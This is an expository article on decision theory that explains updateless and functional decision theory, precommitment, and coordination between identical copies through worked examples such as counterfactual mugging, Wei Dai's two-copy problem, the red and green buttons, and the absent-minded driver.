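# How an agent coordinates with its copies and its earlier selves when the earlier selves planned badly

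## Policies, priors and precommitments

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, a company or a computer program, should choose given what it believes and wants. In the simplest problems, the agent acts alone and nothing around it depends on how it chooses. Problems are harder when someone else can predict the agent's choice and acts on the prediction, or when several copies of the agent each have a choice to make. The agent then often does best by fixing one plan in advance and keeping to it, even when another action looks better at the time.

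It helps to treat the *earlier self* who makes a plan and the *later self* who has to carry it out as two separate decision-makers with the same goals but different knowledge. The earlier self has seen less and thought less, and it may lack concepts that turn out to be essential, so a plan that was sensible to make can be a poor one to follow. Much of the discussion of such plans has taken place on LessWrong, a web forum that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky started in February 2009, according to *Timeline of decision theory*. Philosophers and computer scientists have also written papers on the subject.

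### Choosing an action and choosing a policy

An everyday example illustrates most of the terms. A woman leaving for work sees a dark or clear sky, then takes an umbrella or leaves it at home. Later it rains or stays dry. The look of the sky is her *observation*, and taking or leaving the umbrella is her *action*. A tree diagram of the example branches first on her observation, then on her action, and then on the weather.

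Her *prior* is the set of probabilities she assigns before taking her observations into account. Suppose she gives 30 per cent to a dark sky followed by rain, 10 to a dark sky and a dry day, 10 to a clear sky followed by rain, and 50 to a clear sky and a dry day. Her *utilities*, numbers for how good each outcome is to her, are 10 for a dry walk without the umbrella, 6 for any walk with it and 0 for a soaking. The *expected utility* of a choice is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

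She can wait, look up, and *update*, which means striking out the branches inconsistent with what she sees and scaling up the rest until they add up to 100 per cent. If the sky is dark, the 30 per cent for rain and the 10 per cent for a dry day become 75 and 25. Leaving the umbrella then has an expected utility of 2.5, against 6 for taking it, so she takes it. If the sky is clear, the chance of rain is only one in six and leaving the umbrella is worth about 8.3, so she leaves it.

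Or, before looking, she can choose a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to every observation she might make. With two observations and two actions, there are four policies, and she can work out what each is worth from her prior alone.

| Policy | Expected utility by the prior |
|---|---|
| Always take the umbrella | 6 |
| Never take it | 6 |
| Take it only under a dark sky | 7.4 |
| Take it only under a clear sky | 4.6 |

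If she follows the best policy, she does what she would have done after updating. The 7.4 is the sum of 2.4 from the dark-sky branches and 5 from the clear-sky branches, and her action under a dark sky affects only the 2.4. She can therefore maximize each part separately, which is what she does when she updates.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) notes that the two methods often agree in this way. It also points out that an agent that chooses policies can always act as if it had updated, because "do whatever an updating agent would do" is itself a policy, whereas an updating agent cannot always act as a policy-choosing agent would. So when the two methods lead to different actions, choosing policies does better, at least as measured by the prior.

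### Counterfactual mugging

The best policy chosen before an observation can differ from the best action chosen after it when the outcome under one observation depends on what the agent would do under another. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) gives the standard example, which involves Omega, the stock name for a reliable predictor in thought experiments.

Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks the agent for $10. On heads it pays the agent $100, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $10 on tails. The agent hears of the arrangement only after the toss, together with the news that the coin came up tails. Omega is honest, the agent will never meet it again, and nothing else hangs on the answer. (Nesov's own stakes were $100 and $10,000; the smaller sums leave the structure alone.)

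There is one point of decision here, after tails, and so there are two policies. With money standing in for utility, the prior values them as follows:

- Pay on tails: ½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45
- Refuse on tails: ½ × $0 + ½ × $0 = $0

The paying policy is better by $45. But an *updateful* agent, meaning one that chooses what is best given everything it has learned, refuses to pay once it learns that the coin came up tails. It now gives heads a probability of zero, so the $100 no longer counts and the choice is between losing $10 and losing nothing. Its arithmetic is correct, and refusing does leave it $10 richer in the situation it is actually in. But Omega can foresee the refusal, so an agent of this kind gets nothing when the coin comes up heads.

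Paying can be the better policy even if Omega sometimes predicts wrongly. Suppose its predictions are right with probability *q*, whether the agent is disposed to pay or to refuse. The paying policy then has an expected value of 50*q* − 5 dollars and the refusing policy 50 − 50*q* dollars, so paying is better when *q* exceeds 0.55.

The problem can also arise without a superhuman predictor who hands out money. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe a card game they regard as equivalent. Alice draws a card, high or low with equal chance, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. The rules reward Bob for honesty, and he is good at working out how Alice thinks.

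If Alice sees a low card, showing it costs her nothing, since *p* falls to 0. But if her policy is to show low cards, Bob will read a hidden card as a high one, so she loses the full dollar on a high card and 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob's *p* stays at one half and she loses 25 cents either way. The low card corresponds to tails. Alice loses 25 cents by hiding it, but the policy of hiding saves her 75 cents when the card is high.

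In *Parfit's hitchhiker*, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, the prediction happens earlier in the agent's own life than the choice. The forum post *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* describes a version with Omega as the driver. The agent is in the desert without money and will soon die of thirst. Omega will drive the agent to the city only if Omega predicts that it will pay $1,000 on arrival, when nobody can force it to. An updateful agent at the cash machine would reason that the ride is over and that paying now would only lose it money. Omega knows this and leaves such an agent in the desert, so only agents who pay reach the city.

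An agent that pays in counterfactual mugging is following a policy that earns money in a branch the agent knows did not happen, whereas the hitchhiker who pays is following the policy that made the rescue possible.

### Precommitment and dynamic consistency

In both stories the agent would gain by precommitting. To *precommit* is to fix now what one will do later, so that the later self does not choose again. In Nesov's example, the agent signs a contract with a third party under which it forfeits $1,000 if Omega asks for its $100 and it refuses. With that penalty, even an updateful agent pays. The decision theorist Wolfgang Schwarz describes a purer form, which some philosophers call *binding*, in which the agent in effect turns its future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without deciding anything.

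Before the toss, an updateful agent would want to bind its later self to pay. It expects $0 if its later self remains free and $45 if its later self has to pay, so it should be willing to give up anything less than $45 for the binding. An agent is *dynamically consistent* if its earlier self never wants to bind its later self to a different choice, so the updateful agent is dynamically inconsistent.

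A more familiar failure is setting an early alarm in the evening and silencing it in the morning. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a LessWrong wiki entry, explains this by how people discount the future. They value a reward more as it gets closer, so their preference for an early start over staying in bed reverses overnight. Preferences don't change this way in counterfactual mugging, where both selves value money the same way and disagree only because one of them has seen how the coin landed.

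The same wiki entry shows that an agent's willingness to pay can depend on which earlier self is asked. Suppose Omega scans the agent to make its prediction, then tosses the coin. Under *causal decision theory*, an agent values an action only for what the action causes. Before the scan, this agent will bind itself to pay if it can, because doing so changes what Omega finds. After the scan it declines, even if it hasn't yet seen the coin, because it can no longer affect the scan. Under *evidential decision theory*, an agent values an action by what it should expect on learning that it has taken that action. This agent normally regards its choice as strong evidence about Omega's prediction, so it agrees to pay both before and after the scan and refuses only once it has seen tails.

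Often an agent has no chance to precommit. The agent in Nesov's story first hears of Omega's arrangement after the coin has landed. Philosophers disagree about whether such agents' losses count against the theory they follow. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) argue that a decision rule is not at fault if it ruins only agents who cannot bind themselves. Meacham (2009) replies in *Binding and Its Consequences* that this defence has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and that we should reject it.

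Another response is to act as though one had made the precommitment. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* presents this as a single commitment to do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. An agent with this commitment pays at the cash machine even though it made no binding agreement in the desert. Demski and Garrabrant describe updateless decision theory similarly, as doing what one's earlier self would have committed to do.

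More exactly, to be *updateless* is to choose the action that belongs to the policy judged best from the prior, even after learning which situation one is in. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, define updatelessness as not conditioning on what one has observed. Leaving aside their notation for causes, the contrast looks like this, where E stands for the expected value, *U* for utility, *o* for the observation, and the upright bar for "given":

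- Updateful: choose the action *a* with the highest E[*U* | *a*, *o*].
- Updateless: choose the policy *π* with the highest E[*U* | *π*], then take the action that *π* assigns to *o*.

The observation is missing from the updateless average. It comes in only afterwards, when the agent looks up which part of the policy applies.

So an updateless agent still uses what it sees. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the forum post that first set out the theory, illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls, drawn without replacement. Before each draw, the agent states the probability of red, and it is scored on accuracy. Under the best policy, it says one half at the first draw and, if a red ball comes out, four ninths at the second. An agent that updated in the ordinary way would give the same figures because, as with the umbrella, what happens after one sequence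 of draws does not depend on what the agent would have said after another.

Soares and Fallenstein mention that the philosopher David Gauthier advocated choosing whole policies in 1994, before Dai's post. In the first version of Dai's theory, UDT 1.0, the agent looks for the best single action, while in UDT 1.1 it looks for the best whole policy.

### Uncertainty about calculations

An agent can be unsure about mathematics as well as about facts that could have been otherwise, such as how a coin lands or what the weather is. For example, someone who has not worked out the millionth decimal digit of pi has no reason to favour even over odd, and could sensibly treat the two as equally likely, although the digit could not have been different. Uncertainty about the results of calculations one has not yet carried out is called *logical uncertainty*.

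Standard probability theory cannot represent logical uncertainty because, as Demski and Garrabrant explain, a probability distribution gives probability 1 to every logical truth. An agent with such beliefs would be *logically omniscient* and would know every digit of pi without calculating, which no real agent does. Dai avoided the problem by assuming that the agent has a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies the missing probabilities, and he listed the handling of logical uncertainty among the open problems.

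An agent that is unsure about mathematics can come to disagree with its earlier self after an hour of calculation, without observing anything new. It is also unclear what should count as its prior, because someone has to decide how much calculation the prior should include. If Omega used a digit of pi instead of the coin, the value of a policy of paying would depend on whether the self judging it had already calculated the digit.

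The earlier self in counterfactual mugging is unusually easy to trust. It knows the coin's odds and Omega's terms, and lacks only the result of the toss. Demski and Garrabrant warn that updateless decision theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee all possible situations. An agent much smaller than its world cannot do this. It has to be able to think of new possibilities as it goes along, so its earlier self does not know enough to make all the decisions.

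How can copies of an agent all act on one plan when they cannot communicate with each other? And should a plan still bind an agent's later self if the earlier self who made it had worse judgment?

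## How identical copies settle on one plan without communicating

Copies of an agent reason in the same way, so each can work out what the others will conclude. The forum post *UDT1.01* (2024) describes an AI that works with clones of itself on an underwater construction project. Water interferes with radio, and swimming back to a meeting place to divide up the work would waste time. Instead, each clone works out the best plan for the whole group and does its share.

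The same post gives an everyday example. Someone who doesn't feel like brushing their teeth late at night realizes that they will face the same choice on many other nights and decide the same way for the same reasons. They are in effect deciding for all those nights at once, so they brush their teeth. This is easier than the clones' problem because the person wants to do the same thing every night, while the clones have to do different things.

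### Dai's two-copy problem

In 2010, Wei Dai noticed that his theory failed on a small problem of this kind. Omega tells an agent that it has copied the agent and numbered the copies 1 and 2. The agent's number is 1. Each copy must choose option A or option B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different options and nothing if they choose the same one.

The copies run the same code and want the same outcome, and they differ only in the number they have seen. Call the code *S*, and think of it as a function that turns an observation into an action. Then *S*(1) is what copy 1 does and *S*(2) is what copy 2 does. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the agent asks what would follow if its code returned one action rather than another on the observation it has made. As a formula:

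- **UDT 1.0:** on seeing *o*, take the action *a* with the highest E[*U* | *S*(*o*) = *a*].

The agent calculates expected value from its prior, so the rule is updateless. But the agent chooses only its action for the observation it receives. Copy 1 chooses *S*(1) and needs a belief about how *S*(2) depends on that choice, and Dai tried both of the obvious ones.

Suppose copy 1 thinks that if it chooses A, copy 2 will choose A as well. Nothing in the problem distinguishes A from B, so copy 1 must also think that if it chooses B, copy 2 will choose B. Copy 1 therefore expects $0 either way. It picks one of the options for no particular reason, copy 2 picks the same one, and they get nothing.

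Suppose copy 1 thinks that if it chooses A, copy 2 will choose B. By symmetry, it also thinks that if it chooses B, copy 2 will choose A. Copy 1 then expects $10 from either option, so it is indifferent and might as well take A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also takes A, so both get nothing instead of the $10 they expected.

A less definite belief doesn't help. Suppose copy 1 thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that copy 2 will choose A, whatever copy 1 does. Then copy 1 prefers B. But if the prior treats the two numbers alike, copy 2 has the same belief about copy 1 and also prefers B. Unless something in the prior or the code treats 1 differently from 2, the copies will always reach the same conclusion, when they need to choose differently. They would do better if each tossed a coin, because they would then differ half the time and average $5.

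Dai had assumed that if each copy chose its best action, taking into account how its choice was linked to the other copy's, the copies would follow the best policy without anyone having to look for it. He learned from the two-copy problem that they might not follow it.

### Choosing the whole policy

Dai's repair was to have the agent choose a whole policy before it consults its observation:

- **UDT 1.1:** find the policy *π* with the highest E[*U* | *S* = *π*]; then, on seeing *o*, take the action *π*(*o*).

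With two numbers and two options, there are four policies to compare.

| Policy | Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | A | A | $0 |
| AB | A | B | $10 |
| BA | B | A | $10 |
| BB | B | B | $0 |

AB and BA tie, so the code needs a tie-breaking rule, such as choosing the policy that comes first alphabetically, which is AB. Both copies do the same calculation and arrive at AB. Each then looks up its own number, so copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B, and each gets $10.

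Any other order would work as well if both copies used it. But if only copy 2 went through the list backwards, it would settle on BA and choose A. Copy 1 would also choose A, and they would get nothing. If each copy broke the tie at random, they would average $5 again.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out the two expected values in full. Let *h* stand for a complete history of what happens and *U*(*h*) for its utility. *M* is the "mathematical intuition" that Dai had left unspecified, and it supplies the probability of each history. The sums run over all histories:

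- UDT 1.0: EU(*o*, *a*) = Σ *M*(*o*, *a*, *h*) × *U*(*h*)
- UDT 1.1: EU(*π*) = Σ *M*(*π*, *h*) × *U*(*h*)

Under UDT 1.0, *M* has to assign a probability to what copy 2 does, supposing that copy 1 chooses A. UDT 1.1 instead supposes a policy, which covers both copies. In Dai's problem, a policy determines the whole history, so *M* has no probabilities left to estimate.

McAllister points out that an agent never has to repeat the UDT 1.1 calculation if it remembers the winning policy. But the number of policies grows so fast that nobody could compare them all in a problem of realistic size.

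### The red and green buttons

UDT 1.0 can also go wrong when there is no tie and the copies should do the same thing. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes an agent that must press a red or a green button. An experimenter then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks it to choose again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing if it presses one of each. It hears these terms beforehand and doesn't forget them.

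The agent should press green twice. But under UDT 1.0 it considers one press at a time, and the value of that press depends on the other one. Let *r* be the prior probability that its other instance (the same agent at the other press) presses red, and suppose for now that the agent sees no link between the two choices.

- Pressing red is worth *r* × $5.
- Pressing green is worth (1 − *r*) × $10.

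Red is better when 5*r* > 10 − 10*r*, or when *r* is above 2/3. If *r* is 0.8, for example, red is worth $4 and green only $2, so the agent presses red. At the other press it reasons the same way and presses red again, and it ends up with $5. Its prediction about its other instance turns out to be right, so it would find no mistake if it checked afterwards.

Under UDT 1.1, the agent compares $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and $0 for either mixture. It presses green whatever *r* is, because the comparison does not involve *r*.

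An agent using UDT 1.0 would also press green if it thought its choice was closely linked to its other instance's. If it thinks the other instance will press green with probability *g* given that it does so itself, green is worth 10*g* dollars and red at most $5, so it presses green whenever *g* is above one half. A high *g* is sensible when the other instance runs the same code, but UDT 1.0 does not guarantee that the agent will believe this. In Dai's problem, believing that the choices are linked leads both copies to expect nothing from either option.

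The problem arises only because the agent can tell the two presses apart. If the experimenter didn't say which press it was, the same code would get the same observation both times and would have to give the same answer. Demski and colleagues note that UDT 1.0 then selects green every time.

### A shared goal is not enough

*UDT1.01* explains the failure by treating the agent in each situation as a separate player in a game. Players that update have different goals, because each cares only about the branch it finds itself in, like the agent that refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging. If they all judge outcomes from the prior instead, they share the same goal and have no conflict, but they can still fail to coordinate.

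A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. Pressing green twice is an equilibrium, and so is pressing red twice, because an instance that switched to green alone would reduce the payoff from $5 to nothing. An agent that picks one action at a time, and takes the rest of its behaviour as given, can therefore get stuck pressing red, even though both instances would prefer the green equilibrium.

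Game theorists call this kind of problem a *stag hunt*. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone. A hunter who expects the other to hunt hares does better to hunt hares too, even though both would rather have the stag. According to the forum post *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, UDT 1.1 "ensures that the agent can hunt stag with itself".

An agent can get stuck in more ways when there are more situations. *UDT1.01* considers a predictor that looks at what an agent would do in four situations, with two possible actions in each. The predictor can assign any payoff to each of the 16 combinations, so the best action in one situation may depend on what the agent would do in the other three. To prove a result about UDT 1.0, Demski and colleagues have to assume that the agent is not caught in such a trap.

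When players share a goal, the best policy is always an equilibrium. If one player could improve on it by changing its own action, the changed policy would be better, and the original would not have been the best. So once the copies have settled on the best policy, none of them has a reason to depart from it.

### The same gap in functional decision theory

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes a close relative of UDT. The agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. In the paper's main formula, as in UDT 1.0, the agent chooses a single action in response to what it has observed.

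The forum post *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* objects that this goes wrong when copies have different roles. Someone copies an agent, makes one copy a guard and the other an inmate at random, and tells each its role. They cannot communicate. Each can cooperate or defect, with these payoffs (the inmate's comes first):

| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| Inmate cooperates | 3, 4 | −5, 6 |
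| Inmate defects | 5, −4 | −1, 0 |

If each copy treats the other's choice as independent of its own, both defect. By defecting, the guard gets 6 instead of 4 if the inmate cooperates, and 0 instead of −4 if the inmate defects. The inmate also does better by defecting, whatever the guard does. The inmate therefore ends up with −1 and the guard with 0, whereas a policy of cooperating in either role would have given them 3 and 4. An agent that knew it was about to enter this game would want to commit to cooperating.

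This argument works only if each copy counts the payoff of its own role and ignores the other role's. An agent that judged from the prior would give each role half the weight. Cooperating would then beat defecting by 3.5 to 0.5 if its counterpart cooperates, and by 0.5 to −0.5 if its counterpart defects. So the agent would cooperate in either role, even if it chose one action at a time. The example shows what an agent loses by updating on its role. The red and green buttons are a cleaner test of choosing single actions, and an agent using the formula from 2017 could get stuck on red if it regarded its two presses as unconnected.

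The remedy, like Dai's, is to have the agent choose among policies. A commenter on the post pointed out a footnote in which Yudkowsky and Soares say that the agent does this in their preferred version of their theory. The post's writer agreed that this solves the problem.

### The dispute over logical correlation

*Logical correlation* is the connection between the results of related calculations. If two programs always give the same output, anyone who learns one program's output also knows the other's. Dai had hoped that agents who reasoned about such connections would reach good joint outcomes, even with agents unlike themselves. The two-copy problem made him doubt this, because he suspected that if an agent could not coordinate with its own copy, logical correlation was too weak to solve the general problem of coordinating with other agents.

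Tyrrell McAllister disagreed, in an exchange with Vladimir Nesov in the comments on the June 2010 forum post *UDT agents as deontologists*. UDT 1.0 doesn't specify *M*, so McAllister looked for one that would let the copies succeed. With the *M* McAllister found, copy 1 is certain that copy 2 will choose B, whatever copy 1 does, and copy 2 is certain that copy 1 will choose A. Copy 1 expects $10 from A and nothing from B, so it chooses A, and copy 2 chooses B for the corresponding reason. Both beliefs are true, and both copies get their $10 without comparing whole policies.

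Nesov called this cheating because McAllister had started from the right answer and supplied the beliefs that lead to it. The same method could get an agent to take any action, including the worst one.

McAllister then proposed three conditions on *M* that do not mention which outcome is good:

- *M* is certain which history would follow from each action.
- The agent actually gets the utility it expects.
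- If someone forced one copy to switch to its other option, the result would be what that copy had predicted for that option.

McAllister went through the possible cases for Dai's problem. Only two versions of *M* met all three conditions. One leads to AB and the other to BA, and both win the money.

This result depends mostly on the third condition. If someone forces copy 1 to switch, copy 2's choice stays the same. So copy 1's predictions can be right for both options only if it correctly predicts copy 2's actual choice. Each copy then makes the best reply to the other's actual choice, so their choices form a Nash equilibrium. In Dai's problem, AB and BA are the only equilibria, so the conditions give the right answers.

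But the red and green buttons have an inferior equilibrium that satisfies McAllister's conditions. Suppose an agent is certain its other instance will press red. It expects $5 from red and nothing from green, so it presses red and gets $5. If someone forced it to press green this once, it would get nothing, as it predicted. All three conditions hold, yet the agent gets only half the money it could have. McAllister was not optimistic that the approach would work in general, and this example supports that doubt.

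Nesov also asked which of the two surviving versions of *M* the agent would have. McAllister answered that the agent's builder could choose one by alphabetical order, much as UDT 1.1 does with policies. Nesov objected that mathematical intuition should be a general method for estimating what will happen from a description of the situation, so nobody can set its results case by case. The description of Dai's problem gives no grounds for certainty that copy 2 will choose B, so the agent ought to be uncertain. Nesov allowed that the agent might have some slight reason to lean one way, and that this could be enough.

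McAllister was right that the formula for UDT 1.0 does not rule out success. But something has to treat the numbers 1 and 2 differently, and nothing in the problem does. In McAllister's solution, the builder writes the difference into each copy's beliefs about the other. Under UDT 1.1, the difference comes from the order in which the code lists policies. Identical copies share that order automatically and can use it without any beliefs about each other.

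Nesov still expected to find a solution that did not rely on deciding in advance. Before the copies see their numbers, one decision can settle what both will do. It is much less clear how a copy that has seen a 1 can influence one that has seen a 2. Yet two agents with nothing in common can face the same problem, and they have no earlier self to plan for them.

In a comment on a later forum post, *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, a reader suggested that UDT 1.1 was basically UDT 1.0 with a way of breaking ties. The post's writer replied with a version of Dai's problem in which both copies prefer AB to BA. This removes the tie, but the writer argued that UDT 1.0 still fails if the agent relies only on what it can prove. Such an agent looks for proofs that a certain utility will follow if every copy with its observation takes a certain action. Copy 1 cannot prove this for any action, because its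 payoff also depends on a copy that has seen a different number. An agent using UDT 1.1 looks for proofs about whole policies, which are easy to find.

In the writer's other example, an experimenter tells each of two players which button to press. If both obey, both win $500; if only one obeys, both win $100; if neither does, they get nothing. The writer thought UDT 1.0 would fail here too, because it would lack a proof. The commenter thought the agent would obey unless it expected its obedience to be correlated with the other player's disobedience. If the agent can use probabilities, the payoffs support the commenter's view, because obeying wins at least $100 and disobeying wins at most $100. So an agent restricted to proofs needs UDT 1.1 in some games that an agent using probabilities could handle without it.

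### What the copies have to share

Dai called his repair straightforward when every agent has the same source code and the same preferences. The copies also need the same prior and the same way of breaking ties, which new copies normally have. If any of these differ, the copies can fail to coordinate even if each one follows UDT 1.1 perfectly.

Dai gave an example in which two agents are identical except for their goals. Each chooses C or D. If they choose the same letter, both get nothing. If they choose different letters, the one who chose D gets 5 and the other gets 4. When each picks the policy that is best for itself, both choose D and get nothing. A fixed order of policies would let them choose different letters, but it would have to favour one agent, and Dai saw no principled way to decide which.

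Differences in the prior can also stop copies from coordinating, even when their goals are the same. Suppose that in the two-copy problem AB still pays each copy $10, but BA pays each of them $8. Both copies choose AB. If copy 2 then finds reason to think BA pays $12 and revises its prior to match, it ranks BA first and chooses A. Copy 1, which still has the old prior, also chooses A. Each does its part of the plan it considers best, but they get nothing, even if copy 2 is right about the $12.

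The copies can know different things without this happening; they have already seen different numbers. Copy 2 could have kept the old prior and treated the news about the $12 as one more observation. It would then use the policy that is best under that prior to decide what to do when it hears such news and copy 1 does not. Copy 1 is going to choose A, so copy 2 should choose B and collect $10. This works only if the prior already allowed for such news.

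Thinking longer can put copies in conflict with each other, just as it can put an agent in conflict with its earlier self. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* treats thinking longer as a kind of updating.

Unrelated agents are worse off, because they may never have had a prior in common. The same post compares their position to a *veil of ignorance*, a device in moral philosophy in which people choose rules as if they did not know which person they would be. People behind the same veil might well agree, but each of them has to construct a veil by deciding what to forget and what to assume, without seeing how the others construct theirs. The post likens this to everyone writing their decisions on slips of paper at the same moment, with no peeking.

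An agent could follow the best joint policy anyway and hope that the others do too. *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* at first suggested that an agent with the same goal as the other players can do this without assuming that they use UDT, since the policy is an equilibrium. A commenter objected that the others might already have settled on a different policy, and an agent that departed from it alone could make things worse. For example, an agent that presses green gets nothing if its partner presses red. The writer conceded that the agent is at most justified in expecting the others to follow the best joint policy, and was unsure even about that.

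Copies that have been apart for a long time fall between these cases. Neither can count on the other having learned or worked out the same things since they separated. But both can remember the prior they had when they separated, and each knows that the other can too. To act on one plan without communicating, they may have to judge it from that old prior, even though both now have better information.

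## Copies that cannot tell which decision they are facing

Dai's two copies could choose different options because each had seen a different number. Without the numbers, they have the same code and the same observation, so they follow the same rule. Whether that rule is "choose A" or "choose B", they make the same choice and get nothing instead of $10 each. UDT 1.1 doesn't help, because with only one possible observation, a policy is a single action.

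The two copies can still average $5 each if each tosses a fair coin, and no other shared rule does better. If each chooses A with probability *p*, they choose differently with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = ½. With numbers, each was sure of $10, so the numbers were worth $5 to each copy.

The two tosses have to be independent. If both copies saw the same toss, or ran the same random-number generator from the same starting value, they would make the same choice again. Each toss is an observation that may differ between the copies, so it works as an unreliable label.

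Sometimes copies should all make the same choice, even though they could earn more by choosing differently. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) describes ten robots that each choose *a*, *b* or *c*. If all choose *a*, they earn 1. If exactly one chooses *b* and the other nine choose *c*, they earn slightly more than 1. Any other combination earns nothing. If the robots all follow the same rule, their best chance of the larger prize is for each to choose *b* one time in ten and *c* otherwise. This succeeds only about 39 per cent of the time, so they should all choose *a*.

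### The absent-minded driver

A single agent with a bad memory can be in the same position as two copies. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) gives the standard example. A driver sits in a bar planning her trip home along a highway with two exits. The first leads to a dangerous area, which is worth 0 to her. The second leads home, worth 4. If she passes both, she must spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The two intersections look alike, and at either one she cannot remember whether she has already passed the other.

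If her plan is always to exit, she gets 0. If it is always to continue, she gets 1. She can never be sure of getting home, but she can do better than 1 by randomizing. Let *p* be the probability that she continues at any intersection. She reaches the motel with probability *p*² and home with probability *p*(1 − *p*), so the plan is worth

V(*p*) = *p*² + 4*p*(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3*p*².

Tossing a coin gives her an expected payoff of 1.25. The slope of V is 4 − 6*p*, which is zero at *p* = 2/3, so her best plan is to continue with probability 2/3, which gives her 4/3.

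A problem arises when she reaches an intersection and reconsiders her plan. Suppose first that she cannot randomize and has planned to continue. She is equally likely to be at either intersection, so exiting seems to be worth 2 on average, compared with 1 for continuing. But if this reasoning would make her exit, she would have exited at the first intersection. She must therefore be at the first intersection now, so she should continue after all.

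Randomizing doesn't remove the difficulty. A driver who continues two times in three passes the first intersection on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so she gives probability 3/5 to being at the first. Suppose she now considers a new value of *p*, to use here and at any intersection still ahead. It seems to be worth

3/5 × (4*p* − 3*p*²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3*p*).

Her planned value of 2/3 scores 1.6 on this formula, while 1/3 scores 1.8. She seems to have a reason to change her plan, although her goals have not changed and she has learned nothing surprising (she always knew she would reach an intersection). Yet a driver who continues with probability 1/3 averages 1 per trip, compared with 4/3 under the original plan.

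The driver would not settle on 1/3 either. If she expects to continue with probability 1/3, she assigns probability 3/4 to being at the first intersection, and the same reasoning then recommends continuing with probability 1/2. It recommends no change only when her probability of continuing is 4/9, which gives an expected payoff of about 1.19.

### What the driver can change

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that there is no paradox. At an intersection, the driver can decide only what to do there. She can't decide for the other intersection, where she isn't, although she knows that she will reason the same way at both. She should therefore compare her two actions while holding her behaviour at the other intersection fixed. If she has planned to continue two times in three, the comparison is:

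- Exit now: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6
- Continue now: 3/5 × (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4) + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

Continuing and exiting are equally good, so she has no reason to depart from her plan. With any other plan, she would have a reason to depart from it, because continuing would be better if she had planned to continue less often, and exiting would be better if she had planned to continue more often.

Piccione and Rubinstein had worked out the same test themselves, and they thought it obvious that the driver should commit to her original plan. But in their reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they denied that holding her choice at the other intersection fixed was the only sensible way to reason. They asked why, if she changes her mind at one intersection and is about to face identical circumstances, she should assume that the change has no bearing on what she will do next.

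That is a good objection for copies running the same code. But a driver who accepts that changing her mind here also changes what she does at the next intersection must accept that it also changes what she did at the previous one, and so affects how likely she is to have got past it. With a new *p*, the probability of being at the first intersection is 1/(1 + *p*), and her expected payoff becomes (8*p* − 6*p*²)/(1 + *p*). This is highest when *p* is about 0.53, which is still not 2/3.

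A commenter on Wei Dai's forum post *the absent minded driver* found that the formula mistakenly counts a trip twice if it passes both intersections, although the driver receives its payoff only once. The numerator is 2V(*p*), and the denominator is the average number of intersections on a trip. So the driver is maximizing her payoff per intersection, which she can raise just by leaving the highway early and meeting fewer of them.

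1/(1 + *p*) is still the right probability for some purposes. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, imagine a passenger in a car that exits at random half the time at each intersection. The passenger, who is as forgetful as the driver, can pay $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both exits. Before the trip, the chance of passing both is 1/4, so a ticket loses $5 on average. At an intersection, the passenger's probability rises to 1/3, so a ticket has an expected gain of $3.33. Buying at every intersection makes $5 per trip on average, because the passenger holds two tickets on every trip that wins. Counting by intersections suits the passenger, who is paid for each ticket, but not the driver, who gets one payoff per trip.

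Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) combine these results in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* by matching ways of forming beliefs to decision theories. The driver can weight each possible trip by the number of intersections it contains, or she can count each trip once and divide its probability equally among its intersections. She can also reason causally, assuming her choice affects only this intersection, or evidentially, expecting that she makes the same choice at the other. The table gives the probability of continuing that each combination supports.

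| | Counting intersections | Counting trips |
|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | 2/3 | 0.74 |
| Evidential reasoning | 0.53 | 2/3 |

Two of the combinations recover the best plan, and the other two do slightly worse. Continuing with probability 0.74 yields about 1.32 per trip, and continuing with probability 0.53 yields about 1.28, compared with 1.33 for the best plan. Neither way of counting is wrong in itself, but each recovers the best plan only when paired with one particular way of reasoning about choices.

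An updateless driver carries out the plan that was best at the bar, without asking which intersection she is at. In Dai's version, she receives a random string at each intersection and follows a rule that returns "exit" for a third of the possible strings. Some commenters found this approach unsatisfying because it does not explain what she should believe about where she is. But it gives an answer even when she cannot randomize, which is to continue at both intersections for a payoff of 1. Aumann and colleagues' test has no solution in that case, because a driver who always continues would prefer to exit and one who always exits would prefer to continue.

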